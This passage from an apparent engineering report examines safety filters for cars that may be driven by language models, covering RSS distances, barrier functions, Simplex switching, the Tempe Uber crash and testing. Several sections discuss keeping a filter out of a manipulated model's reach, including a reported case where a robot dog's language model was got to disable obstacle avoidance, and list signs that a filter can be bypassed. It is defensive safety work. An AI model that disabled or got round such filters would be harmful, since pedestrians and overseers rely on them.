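Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

v < 2a(g/w − t)

For a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, with the same delay and braking as before, the limits are:

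| Sideways gap between the hidden person and the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 9 km/h |
| 1.5 metres | 25 km/h |
| 2 metres | 40 km/h |

In the running example, the middle of the lane is 1.8 metres past the van, so a car of ordinary width passes within about a metre of the van. The car's safe speed there is about 9 km/h. If the person runs at 10 km/h, they cross a one-metre gap in less than the half-second delay, so no speed is low enough to guarantee that the car stops in time.

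Graubohm and colleagues found similar limits in simulation. They assumed a one-second reaction time, braking of 6.5 metres per second squared and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a car passing one metre from a large camper van had to begin slowing about 20 metres before reaching it. The permitted speed fell below 1 metre per second for a short stretch.

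In a narrower street with three camper vans, the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. Under worst-case assumptions, with a sprinting pedestrian and black ice, it took 76 seconds. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that the public, along with developers, should have a say in which of these collisions a car need not be able to avoid.

Developers can still reduce this trade-off. Leaving more room beside parked vehicles helps most, and sensors at the front corners can detect a pedestrian behind a van sooner than one on the roof can. At a one-metre gap, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds also helps, raising the safe speed from 9 to 18 km/h.

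### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A filter needs a precise rule for when to intervene. One published method is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense principles:

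1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to respect it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS calculates a safe distance from each other road user. When the real distance falls below it, the car has a short response time and must then brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again. For a car following another, the safe distance is:

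d_min = vρ + ½a₁ρ² + (v + a₁ρ)²/(2a₂) − v_f²/(2a₃)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time.
- a₁ is the most the car behind may accelerate during the response time.
- a₂ is the least it will brake afterwards.
- a₃ is the most the car in front is expected to brake.

A negative result counts as zero. For a person standing in the car's path, v_f is zero, so the last term disappears. With the numbers from the stopping example and a₁ set at 2 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 25.7 metres instead of 23. The extra distance allows for a car that is still speeding up when the danger begins. The allowance suits a car driven by a language model, since a manipulated model may be commanding throttle at that moment.

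Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which follows the rule will never run into the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the software inside. The ordinary driving software can stay in control while the distance is safe, and a simple braking controller takes over when it isn't.

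The assumptions are harder to guarantee than the mathematics. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that road and vehicle conditions vary widely and that a car may not have exact values for them. If a developer sets the parameters for a dry road, the safe distance is too short on ice, but setting them for ice makes the car drive far too cautiously in summer.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to adapt the limits to the conditions. That could help on a wet road, but it lets a language model influence the filter meant to restrict a language model's commands. A cautious design would let the model lengthen the safe distance but never shorten it.

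RSS also makes assumptions about pedestrians, for example that a person standing on a residential road has a response time of 0.5 seconds and can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. Under these assumptions, the person could move at most 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car only has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. But someone who hasn't noticed the car may keep walking. In the 2.8 seconds the car in the stopping example needs to stop, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.9 metres.

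The car's duties under RSS also depend on right of way. The car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out at a safe distance, the car must brake. If they step out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. The car may also assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle won't suddenly enter the road.

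These are assumptions about blame, and a pedestrian can die in a collision for which the car is not to blame. Graubohm and colleagues make this criticism and also find Mobileye's guidance on hidden pedestrians contradictory. Mobileye considers it too defensive to expect a person behind every obstruction, yet it clears the car of responsibility only if the car's average speed between the person's appearance and the impact was lower than the person's. Meeting that condition could require driving below 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, close to the 9 km/h calculated above. A developer can use the RSS distance formula but should choose and justify separate assumptions about hidden people.

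### Control barrier functions

RSS does not restrict the car until it crosses a threshold, then requires firm braking. A control barrier function can instead tighten the limit gradually. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method and tests it on simulated cruise control and lane keeping.

The designer chooses a quantity, h, that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a person standing in the car's path, h can be the distance to spare after a full stop:

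h = D − vt − v²/(2a)

Here D is the distance to the person. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy this inequality:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that starts at zero and rises with h. The condition lets the margin shrink, but only slowly when it is small and not at all once it reaches zero. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never has a negative one.

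The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. If γ is 1 per second, the margin may shrink each second by no more than its own current size. For this margin, ḣ equals −v − (t + v/a) × acceleration, so the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration. At 50 km/h, with the same delay and braking as before, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Margin | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 17 metres | Speeding up by at most 1.1 m/s² |
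| 30 metres | 7 metres | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 23 metres | 0 metres | Braking at 4.9 m/s² or more |

The filter leaves the model's command unchanged if it already brakes hard enough, and otherwise replaces it with the closest permitted command. Ames and colleagues do this with a quadratic program, a standard calculation that finds the smallest change satisfying a set of limits. A car's computer repeats the calculation many times a second. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives a version for these repeated steps, in which each new margin must be at least a fixed fraction of the previous one.

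The designer also has to make sure that the car can brake as hard as the filter requires. Ames and colleagues' first cruise controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking because their calculation put no limit on force. They then built force limits into the barrier itself. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the calculation may have no solution when safety limits conflict with the machine's physical limits. A car needs a fixed response for that case, normally full braking.

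*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that researchers have attached barrier filters to vision-language-action models that control robot arms. A robot arm can usually stop within centimetres, so success there is weak evidence that the filters would work on a car.

### Five rules that limit the command

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published a filter for cars in August 2026. They call it a neuro-symbolic guard because it applies explicit rules to the output of a neural network. The filter represents throttle and brake as one number, u, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and steering as a second number, s. Each of its five rules sets a bound on one of these numbers.

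| Rule | Command it limits | Basis for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | u | An RSS-style stopping distance |
| Speed limit | u | The urban speed limit |
| Red light | u | The distance to the stop line |
| Pedestrian | u | The distance to anyone in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it |
| Steering stability | s | A steering range that narrows as speed rises |

The obstacle rule applies only to objects in a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. It uses two kinds of detection. One combines camera images with radar speeds, and the other uses radar alone to find solid objects of any kind. In one simulated scene, the driving model mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car.

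The guard then moves the model's command to the nearest one that satisfies all five rules. This correction is simple because each rule limits only one number. The guard lowers u to the strictest bound if it is too high, moves s back into its permitted range if it is outside, and leaves a safe command unchanged. Engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

The pedestrian rule first works out the highest speed from which the car could stop in the available distance, d:

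v_stop = √(2a_b d)

Here a_b is the braking rate that the rule assumes. The bound on u is:

(v_stop − v_ref) / v_comfort

The result stays between −1 and 1. For a pedestrian, v_ref is the worst-case speed at which the car and the person approach each other. The constant v_comfort sets how strongly the guard reacts to excess speed.

Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h, a person is 25 metres ahead, and the model commands 30% throttle. The following constants are illustrative:

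- The rule keeps a buffer of 2 metres, so d is 23 metres.
- It assumes gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, so v_stop is 11.7 metres per second.
- It adds a walking speed of 1.4 to the car's 13.9 metres per second, so v_ref is 15.3.
- v_comfort is 5 metres per second.

The bound is (11.7 − 15.3) / 5, or about −0.71. The guard changes u from 0.3 to −0.71, which means 71% braking, and leaves the steering the same.

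That correction is not yet firm enough to stop the car in time. If full braking slows the car at 6 metres per second squared, 71% slows it at about 4.3. After a half-second delay, the car has 18.1 metres left and must slow at 5.3 metres per second squared to stop before reaching the person. If it kept braking at 4.3, it would hit the person at about 23 km/h. Immediate full braking would have stopped it with 2 metres to spare.

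The bound tightens as the car gets closer, which would offset some of the shortfall, and the obstacle rule may require harder braking. But the pedestrian formula has no term for delay, so its constants have to compensate. If the formula used an assumed braking rate of 6 metres per second squared instead of 3, the bound would be +0.26. The guard would then only reduce the throttle at a point where the car should be braking hard.

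A developer should therefore simulate the whole stop, including the delay, with a model that keeps commanding throttle. A safer rule would trigger full braking as soon as the distance to the person falls to the full stopping distance.

### Fewer collisions and slower driving

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated routes in matched pairs. Each pair presents an equivalent traffic situation at the same place, once in a familiar form and once with unfamiliar objects, layouts or behaviour. The researchers ran each of the 100 unfamiliar routes three times with different random seeds.

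| Result on unfamiliar routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Route completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The guard more than halved collisions with pedestrians, from about 19 to about nine in 300 runs. With so few collisions, the true size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the overall scores for the unguarded model come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves with the same model weights.

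The driving model, TFv6, learned to drive by imitation and uses cameras, lidar and radar. It is not a language model, and the researchers tested no attacks. The results show that a filter can catch many of the ordinary errors of a conventional neural network. Such a filter should also limit the commands of a manipulated language model if it gets accurate information about the scene, but the tested filter gets its detections and planned path from the driving network itself.

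The guard also reduced performance on familiar routes, where the driving model made fewer mistakes. The share of routes completed cleanly fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, and on Bench2Drive it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The share of runs that timed out rose by five to eight percentage points. One cause was that when the planned path led into the oncoming lane, the guard could stop the car but could not plan a better path.

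A single driving score can hide this trade-off. On the unfamiliar routes, the score barely changed, from 79.5 to 80.0. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that in CARLA, a collision with a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50, and each case of driving too slowly can multiply it by 0.70. Two cases of slow driving can therefore multiply the score by 0.49, so a car that is slow twice can score worse than one that hits a person once. An assessor should ask for pedestrian collisions as a separate figure.

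Other filters have the same problem with stalled cars. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested several filters on Fail2Drive with a different driving model, SparseDriveV2. Braking under RSS reduced the share of routes completed cleanly from 63.8% to 55.6%. *CoSafe* (2026), which coordinates several automated vehicles, stops them all when they are already too close to resolve a conflict by moving forward. This often turns an imminent collision into a deadlock. The system also takes about 80 milliseconds to calculate an intervention, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 metres in that time. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that barrier filters can also get stuck, because the nearest safe action can keep a robot safe in front of an obstacle without ever getting it past. Its proposed repair keeps the safety limit fixed and favours permitted actions that lead round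 the obstacle.

AutoAgent0 adds a recovery step for when its rule-based check rejects all the driving model's proposed paths. A vision-language model selects a manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or steering round the obstacle, and the same check must approve the new path before the car follows it. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Version | Collisions per route | Routes completed cleanly |
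|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule-based checks | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With checks and better detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With checks, better detection and recovery | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Better detection reduced collisions and let more cars finish, because the checks stopped fewer of them for objects that weren't there. Recovery got more cars moving again but nearly tripled collisions compared with the version that only braked. Recovery decisions take seconds, which is acceptable once a car has stopped. If someone is still on the crosswalk, the car should wait until they are clear before starting recovery.

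## Keeping the safety filter out of the model's reach

A safety filter cannot protect pedestrians if someone can get the language model to switch it off. This happened to obstacle avoidance on a commercial robot dog that Robey and colleagues tested. If the filter carries the strictest safety requirement, ISO 26262 also requires it to be sufficiently independent of the model, so the carmaker has to prove that the filter is independent and that its braking rule works.

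### What independence requires

The model should have no command that switches off the filter, changes its settings or delays it. Telling the model not to use such commands is not enough, because they would still exist in the software. The wiring should enforce the limit, so that the brakes, throttle and steering accept commands only from the filter, and the model can only send requests to the filter.

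*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this arrangement on a small wheeled rover. A program called a hypervisor divided the rover's computer into two isolated parts. One had a camera, an internet connection and a neural network that chose the speed and direction. The other had the lidar, the safety monitor and the only link to the motors, but no internet connection. When the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, the monitor capped the speed near walls and the rover finished the course. This attack changed only the network's output, so it didn't test whether a real attacker could break through the isolation.

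The rover's monitor also runs on a timer, so a slow network cannot delay it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. A car's filter should also run at a fixed rate, whether or not the model has produced an output, and treat a late output as missing.

Giving the safety filter its own sensors, computer and power supply costs more, and the rover had only some of this separation. The monitor relied on lidar because it measures distance directly, but the network got its distances from the same lidar, so a fault there would have given both wrong distances. The monitor and the network also ran on one circuit board. In a car, a failure of that board or its power supply could leave the car moving with neither the network nor the filter working. A developer who can't fit a second computer can at least give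 the brakes their own power and have them stop the car if the filter's regular signal disappears.

The filter also has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help from the model. Stopping in the lane needs only the brakes and enough steering to stay in it. Pulling over is much harder for simple software because it also has to find a clear space and check for cyclists alongside. Stopping in the lane is usually acceptable on a city street, but on a motorway it exposes the occupants to fast traffic. The carmaker should decide which kind of stop each road requires, then test that stop with the model's computer switched off.

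### The 2018 Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. No language model was involved, but the crash is relevant to cars that use one because Uber had delayed or disabled the protections that should have worked when the driving software failed.

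The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 seconds | Lidar detected an object of unknown type, and the system predicted that it would stay still. |
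| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 seconds | The system classified her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 seconds | It returned to "other". She was now partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer round her. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and recognised an emergency. A one-second delay before braking began. |
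| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turned the steering wheel. |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Even with half a second's delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 75 metres. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore kept losing track of her movement across the road, and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

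Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no warning. Uber had programmed the system to slow down gradually if it still couldn't prevent a collision within its braking limit. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

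Full braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut that speed to about 29 km/h. The real reduction would have been smaller because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase. The system took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left.

The Volvo had a factory emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might have misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one braking command over another.

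Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. It braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's own system recognised the emergency. Volvo made the car and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the true success rate may be lower. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so both problems could be fixed.

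The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. By then, she was almost the only protection left. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017.

### How Simplex hands control to a simpler controller

Simplex is an established design for keeping a dependable backup behind software that engineers cannot fully verify. It pairs a complex controller, which drives well, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. A monitor selects which one is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to large AI models. The model proposes actions,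 but its authority to move the vehicle depends on the monitor.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still stop the car. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h towards a person on a crosswalk and the monitor checks ten times a second. At each check, it follows these steps:

1. It measures the car's speed and the distance to the person.
2. It assumes the worst that the model could do before the next check. If full throttle adds 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 1.4 metres and reaches 51 km/h.
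3. It calculates the distance that the simple controller would then need to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 23.9 metres.
4. It adds the two distances. If the person is more than 25.3 metres away, the model keeps control until the next check.
5. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

Like other safety filters, the monitor works whatever the reason for a bad command, but it has to check often. With only two checks a second, the threshold rises to 34.8 metres, so the simple controller would take over much earlier and more often. The rule also cannot protect someone who steps out from behind a van closer than the threshold, so the lower speed limits beside parked vehicles still apply.

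Handing control back needs its own rule, or the two controllers could alternate several times a second. In *Causal Scene Narration*, the simple controller stayed in charge for at least 20 steps, or about one second. On the rover, a person had to approve a restart after a full stop. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), if the safety layer steps in because the driving software has missed an obstacle, the car abandons its trip until the fault is resolved. That rule would be sensible for a driverless taxi, because a model that has missed one pedestrian may miss others.

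A Simplex switch protects pedestrians only if the conditions that trigger it involve pedestrians. *Causal Scene Narration* added one to the language-based driving model LMDrive, to hand control to a simple controller if the planned path contradicted a turn instruction or the car was stuck. Neither happened on any of the 16 test routes, so the switch was never triggered, and only the separate limits on steering and throttle had any effect. An assessor should therefore ask for tests in which engineers make the model fail on purpose and confirm that the simple controller takes over.

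### When the filter and the model miss the same person

A filter that the model can't switch off may still fail when the model does if both use the same information. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard with five rules for throttle, brake and steering, but it takes its object detections from the same calculation that produces the driving command.

If the network fails to detect a person in a dark coat on the crosswalk and commands throttle, the pedestrian rule receives an empty list of pedestrians and leaves the command unchanged. This is a common-cause failure because the same missed detection causes both errors. Checking the rule more often or proving its mathematics correct would not prevent it.

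The guard's radar-only detection can catch some of these misses, but only in the corridor around the network's planned path. When that path swerves around something, the guard checks an even narrower strip, so a wrong path can make the guard ignore a real obstacle. A more independent filter would predict the car's path from its measured speed and steering angle.

*Synergistic Simplex* proves a rule about which data a filter may share with the model. Suppose a program prepares sensor data for the model's detector, and a fault in that program makes the detector miss a person. If the filter has its own detector and does not use the faulty data, it still brakes. If it does use the data, the probability of an unsafe outcome is:

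p = f₁ × f₃

- f₁ is the probability that the missed detection leads to an unsafe command.
- f₃ is the probability that the same fault also corrupts the filter.

With separate data, f₃ is zero, so p is zero too. If f₁ were 50% and f₃ were 80%, p would be 40%. The filter must therefore not use any output that also feeds the detector it checks.

The paper does allow the filter to use outputs that neither feed that detector nor depend on it, such as lane markings. This exception is risky when one large network produces both the lane and obstacle outputs. The two may share early layers, and a fault there could corrupt both, even though neither feeds the other. The guarantee does not cover cases where both are wrong.

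### Comparing the remedies

Developers can reduce common-cause failures with a separate sensor, a separate detector or a lower speed when the sensors disagree. Each covers different faults.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What can still defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate radar or lidar channel | A person the cameras miss because of darkness or glare | A fault in that sensor, or a person who reflects too little of its signal | Extra hardware, and false alarms from harmless objects |
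| Separate detector on the same sensors | Errors inside the driving model, including those caused by manipulation | A dirty or failed sensor that both detectors use | Extra computing |
| Lower speed when sensors disagree | A person that only one sensor detects | A person that every sensor misses | Slower trips |

In Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian before lidar did, although its first classification was wrong. That favours a channel that responds to any solid object in the car's way without needing to know what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* does this with lidar and a simple geometric method that finds clusters of points. Its designers can state exactly when detection is guaranteed:

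height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the method. With illustrative values of 0.02 for k and 0.4 metres for b, the filter is guaranteed to detect a child one metre tall within 30 metres. A car with the same half-second delay and braking as before can stop in that distance from 58 km/h. Someone lying on the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, would be shorter than b, so the guarantee would not cover them at any distance. An assessor should therefore ask which people the maximum speed is based on.

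The guarantee also assumes that obstacles do not move, and the paper says crossing traffic remains an open problem. In its tests, the lidar took only two measurements a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between them. The method is a good basis for a pedestrian filter, but a developer would have to use a faster sensor and extend the proof to cover people who walk into the lane.

A separate detector is cheaper, since it can use the cameras and lidar already on the car. A second neural network trained on similar data is less useful, because both networks may miss the same pedestrians. A simple geometric detector makes different mistakes and is easier to verify.

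Slowing down gives the car time to resolve a disagreement between its sensors. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when lidar reports an object 40 metres ahead and the cameras report a clear road. If the car waits half a second and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches 30 km/h with about 12 metres left. At that speed it needs 10 metres to stop, and both sensors have had more than two extra seconds to confirm the object. If it was a false alarm, the car has lost a little time without braking hard. The rover's monitor also reduced speed before stopping, but in response to distance rather than disagreement. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor lowered the speed limit to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover.

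For a car that drives near pedestrians every day, the best combination is a separate lidar or radar channel with a geometric detector, plus a rule that slows the car when the detector's output conflicts with the model's. The slowdown rule alone is the weakest choice because it does nothing when every sensor misses the pedestrian.

### False braking and the pressure to weaken the filter

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training inside a model cannot be enough, because nothing outside the model stops an unsafe action when the training fails. It recommends passing every command through a separate guardrail that the model cannot bypass. The guardrail should not share the model's parameters or training goals, and should share as little of the model's training data as possible. Developers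 can then test and update the guardrail separately.

Their paper supports this with reasoning and hypothetical examples, not experiments. The Tempe crash provides real-world evidence for part of the argument, since the car's built-in emergency brake might have prevented the death if it had been active. The case for separation is strong, but some of the practical objections to filters are strong too.

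One objection is that filters brake unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* tested this in simulation with an obstacle in the next lane, which the car could safely pass. With no filter, the car finished all ten runs. A strictly separate filter stopped it in nine of the ten. When the filter could also use lane markings from the driving network, the car finished seven runs, but the filter then relied on the shared data described above.

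Needless braking can also lead to rear-end crashes. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many followed a false alarm, so these figures do not show that filters cause such crashes, but they are a reason to examine how test cars behave towards the traffic behind them.

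Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 33 km/h. That could injure the people inside, but they have seat belts and crumple zones to protect them, while a pedestrian hit at the same speed has no protection. The risk of a rear-end crash is therefore a good reason to reduce false alarms, but not to delay braking when someone is in the lane.

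The most serious objection is that false alarms put pressure on engineers to weaken the filter. Uber added its one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Nesti and colleagues faced a milder version of the same choice, and kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. That was reasonable for a slow rover with no people around, but pedestrians step off the kerb into a car's side zone.

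*Synergistic Simplex* also tested a better way to reduce false stops. The filter sent the obstacle's position to the planner, then checked the planner's new path before the car followed it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, and the filter could still brake if the new path was unsafe. Kim and colleagues also warn against letting each guardrail add its own safety margin, because the combined margins can leave no acceptable action. They suggest that the plan check should approve a manoeuvre if the final filter can keep people at a safe distance throughout. A car could then pass a parked van slowly instead of staying behind it.

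After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the delay had been unnecessary, but Uber was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so the result may not hold on faster roads. Uber also moved its operational safety team out of the operations department and made it independent of the developers. A carmaker should likewise give an independent safety team control of the filter's settings, so that engineers who receive complaints about harsh braking cannot relax them on their own.

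### Signs that independence has been lost

An assessor can look for these signs in the car's design, its test records and its behaviour:

- The model, the voice assistant or a remote operator can switch off the filter or change its settings.
- The filter reacts more slowly when the model is busy, or stops working when the model crashes.
- The car cannot brake to a stop with the model's computer unplugged.
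- Covering one camera makes the model and the filter lose the same pedestrian.
- The filter needs the model's object labels or planned path to decide whether to brake.
- The same model both plans and supervises. One variant of *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a language-model driving planner, combines these roles in a single call, though its main version separates them.
- The factory emergency brake turns off when the automated system turns on.
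- The filter has never intervened, even in tests where engineers made the model fail.
- An update to the model also changes the filter, and nobody repeats the filter's tests.
- After complaints about false braking, someone added a delay or raised a threshold without testing how much later the car now brakes for a pedestrian.

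## Testing the whole system and estimating the remaining risk

An inspection can confirm that the safety filter has its own sensor, power supply and connection to the brakes, but finding out whether the car stops for a person in time requires testing the complete car with the language model and every guardrail running.

### Four stages, from recordings to the road

The usual order of testing puts real people at risk last.

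| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | How often the model proposes a dangerous plan from real images, and how often the plan check misses one | What would have happened after the car braked |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether a wrong decision ends in a collision, over thousands of runs | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave like the simulated ones |
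| Track with dummy pedestrians | The real delay, stopping distance and impact speed | How the car copes with the variety of real streets and people |
| Supervised road driving | False alarms, and situations that nobody thought to simulate | How an emergency would have ended if the supervisor had not taken over |

In tests on recorded scenes, the tester compares each point on the model's path with the pedestrian's recorded position at that moment. Running the model on the car's own computer gives realistic delays. But the recording stays the same whatever the model decides, as in GuardAD's dashcam tests.

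In a closed-loop simulation, a late decision affects what happens next. *TeraSim* (2025) also shows how a simulator can estimate a crash rate by generating realistic traffic instead of running a list of prepared emergencies. In about 6,000 episodes, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of every object, so poor perception did not cause these crashes. For the same reason, this set-up cannot detect whether a model misses people in dark coats. To test for that, the simulator has to produce camera images and lidar signals for the car's own perception software.

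In a track test, a soft dummy on a motorised platform moves out from behind a parked van. The team measures the time from when the dummy first appears to when full braking starts. The hazard analysis limits this time to 0.4 seconds. The team should repeat the test on a wet surface and with a child-sized dummy. However, a dummy may reflect radar differently from a person, and the test doesn't cover pedestrians who hesitate or turn back.

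On public roads, all the guardrails stay on and a trained supervisor sits at the wheel. The crash in Tempe showed that supervisors can fail too, so a car should pass the earlier stages of testing before it reaches public roads. When a supervisor brakes, engineers can replay the moment in simulation without the braking and estimate what the car would have done. They should test manipulated instructions only in simulation and on the track, away from real pedestrians.

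Engineers should also reproduce failures from later test stages in earlier ones. If the car hits a dummy on the track, they can rebuild the scene in the simulator and rerun it after every software update.

### Guardrails on and off

A good test result for the whole car does not show which part of the system produced it. The language model may have happened to choose safe actions during that test, or the filter may have blocked unsafe ones every time. Testers therefore need to run the same scenes with each guardrail on and off.

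Suppose engineers replace the model's output with a dangerous plan in 1,000 simulated runs, each with a pedestrian in the car's path. These results are invented:

| Plan check | Safety filter | Collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1,000 |
| On | Off | 50 |
| Off | On | 100 |
| On | On | 5 if the two fail independently, 50 if the filter fails whenever the plan check does |

The first three rows are the same in both cases. A developer who tests the guardrails separately and multiplies the results could be wrong by a factor of ten, and would find the error only by running the system with both guardrails switched on.

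Engineers can estimate what would happen without a filter by recording the model's command before the filter changes it, then simulating that command. They use simulation because they can't switch off the filter on a public road.

Each run also needs a record of which link in the chain failed. Besides each instruction and its source, the log should contain the model's output, the plan check's verdict, the filter's detections and the final brake command, all with times. Suppose a simulated car hits the pedestrian behind the van at 16 km/h, and the log shows the following:

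1. The model read a misleading sign and chose "proceed".
2. The plan check approved the path because its list of pedestrians was empty.
3. The filter detected the person as soon as they came into view, 14 metres ahead.
4. Braking began 0.6 seconds later, although the requirement was 0.4.

A team that recorded only "collision after misleading sign" would probably retrain the model. The log shows the filter's delay also needs fixing, because a filter that met the requirement would have stopped the car despite the sign.

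An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why the log should record the source of a message. In January 2026, a remote assistant answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car near a stopped school bus. According to the NTSB, the car then set off and passed it while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Investigators need to know why the assistant gave that answer and why no later check prevented the car from passing.

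### Generating scenes with people behind parked vehicles

A simulated pedestrian has to step out at the right moment, or the car will pass in front of or behind them. Testers usually start the pedestrian when the car reaches a trigger distance, chosen so that both would reach the same point at the same time if the car did not brake. In the running example, the middle of the lane is 3.8 metres from the kerb. With the car travelling at 40 km/h, the trigger distance is 30 metres for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second and 15 metres for a person running at 10 km/h.

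Testers can then vary the car's speed, the person's speed and height, the gap beside the van, the lighting and the road surface. Five values for each of these six variables would give 15,625 combinations, so it is more efficient to start with a coarse selection and add runs where the outcome changes from a stop to a collision.

Language models can propose scenes a tester would not think of. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe one such system, ScenGE, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. It starts with a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner, and a language model adds one road user who creates a danger. To keep the danger plausible, the model draws on 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving tests and 14 common types of pre-crash situation. ScenGE then converts the result into code for the CARLA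 simulator.

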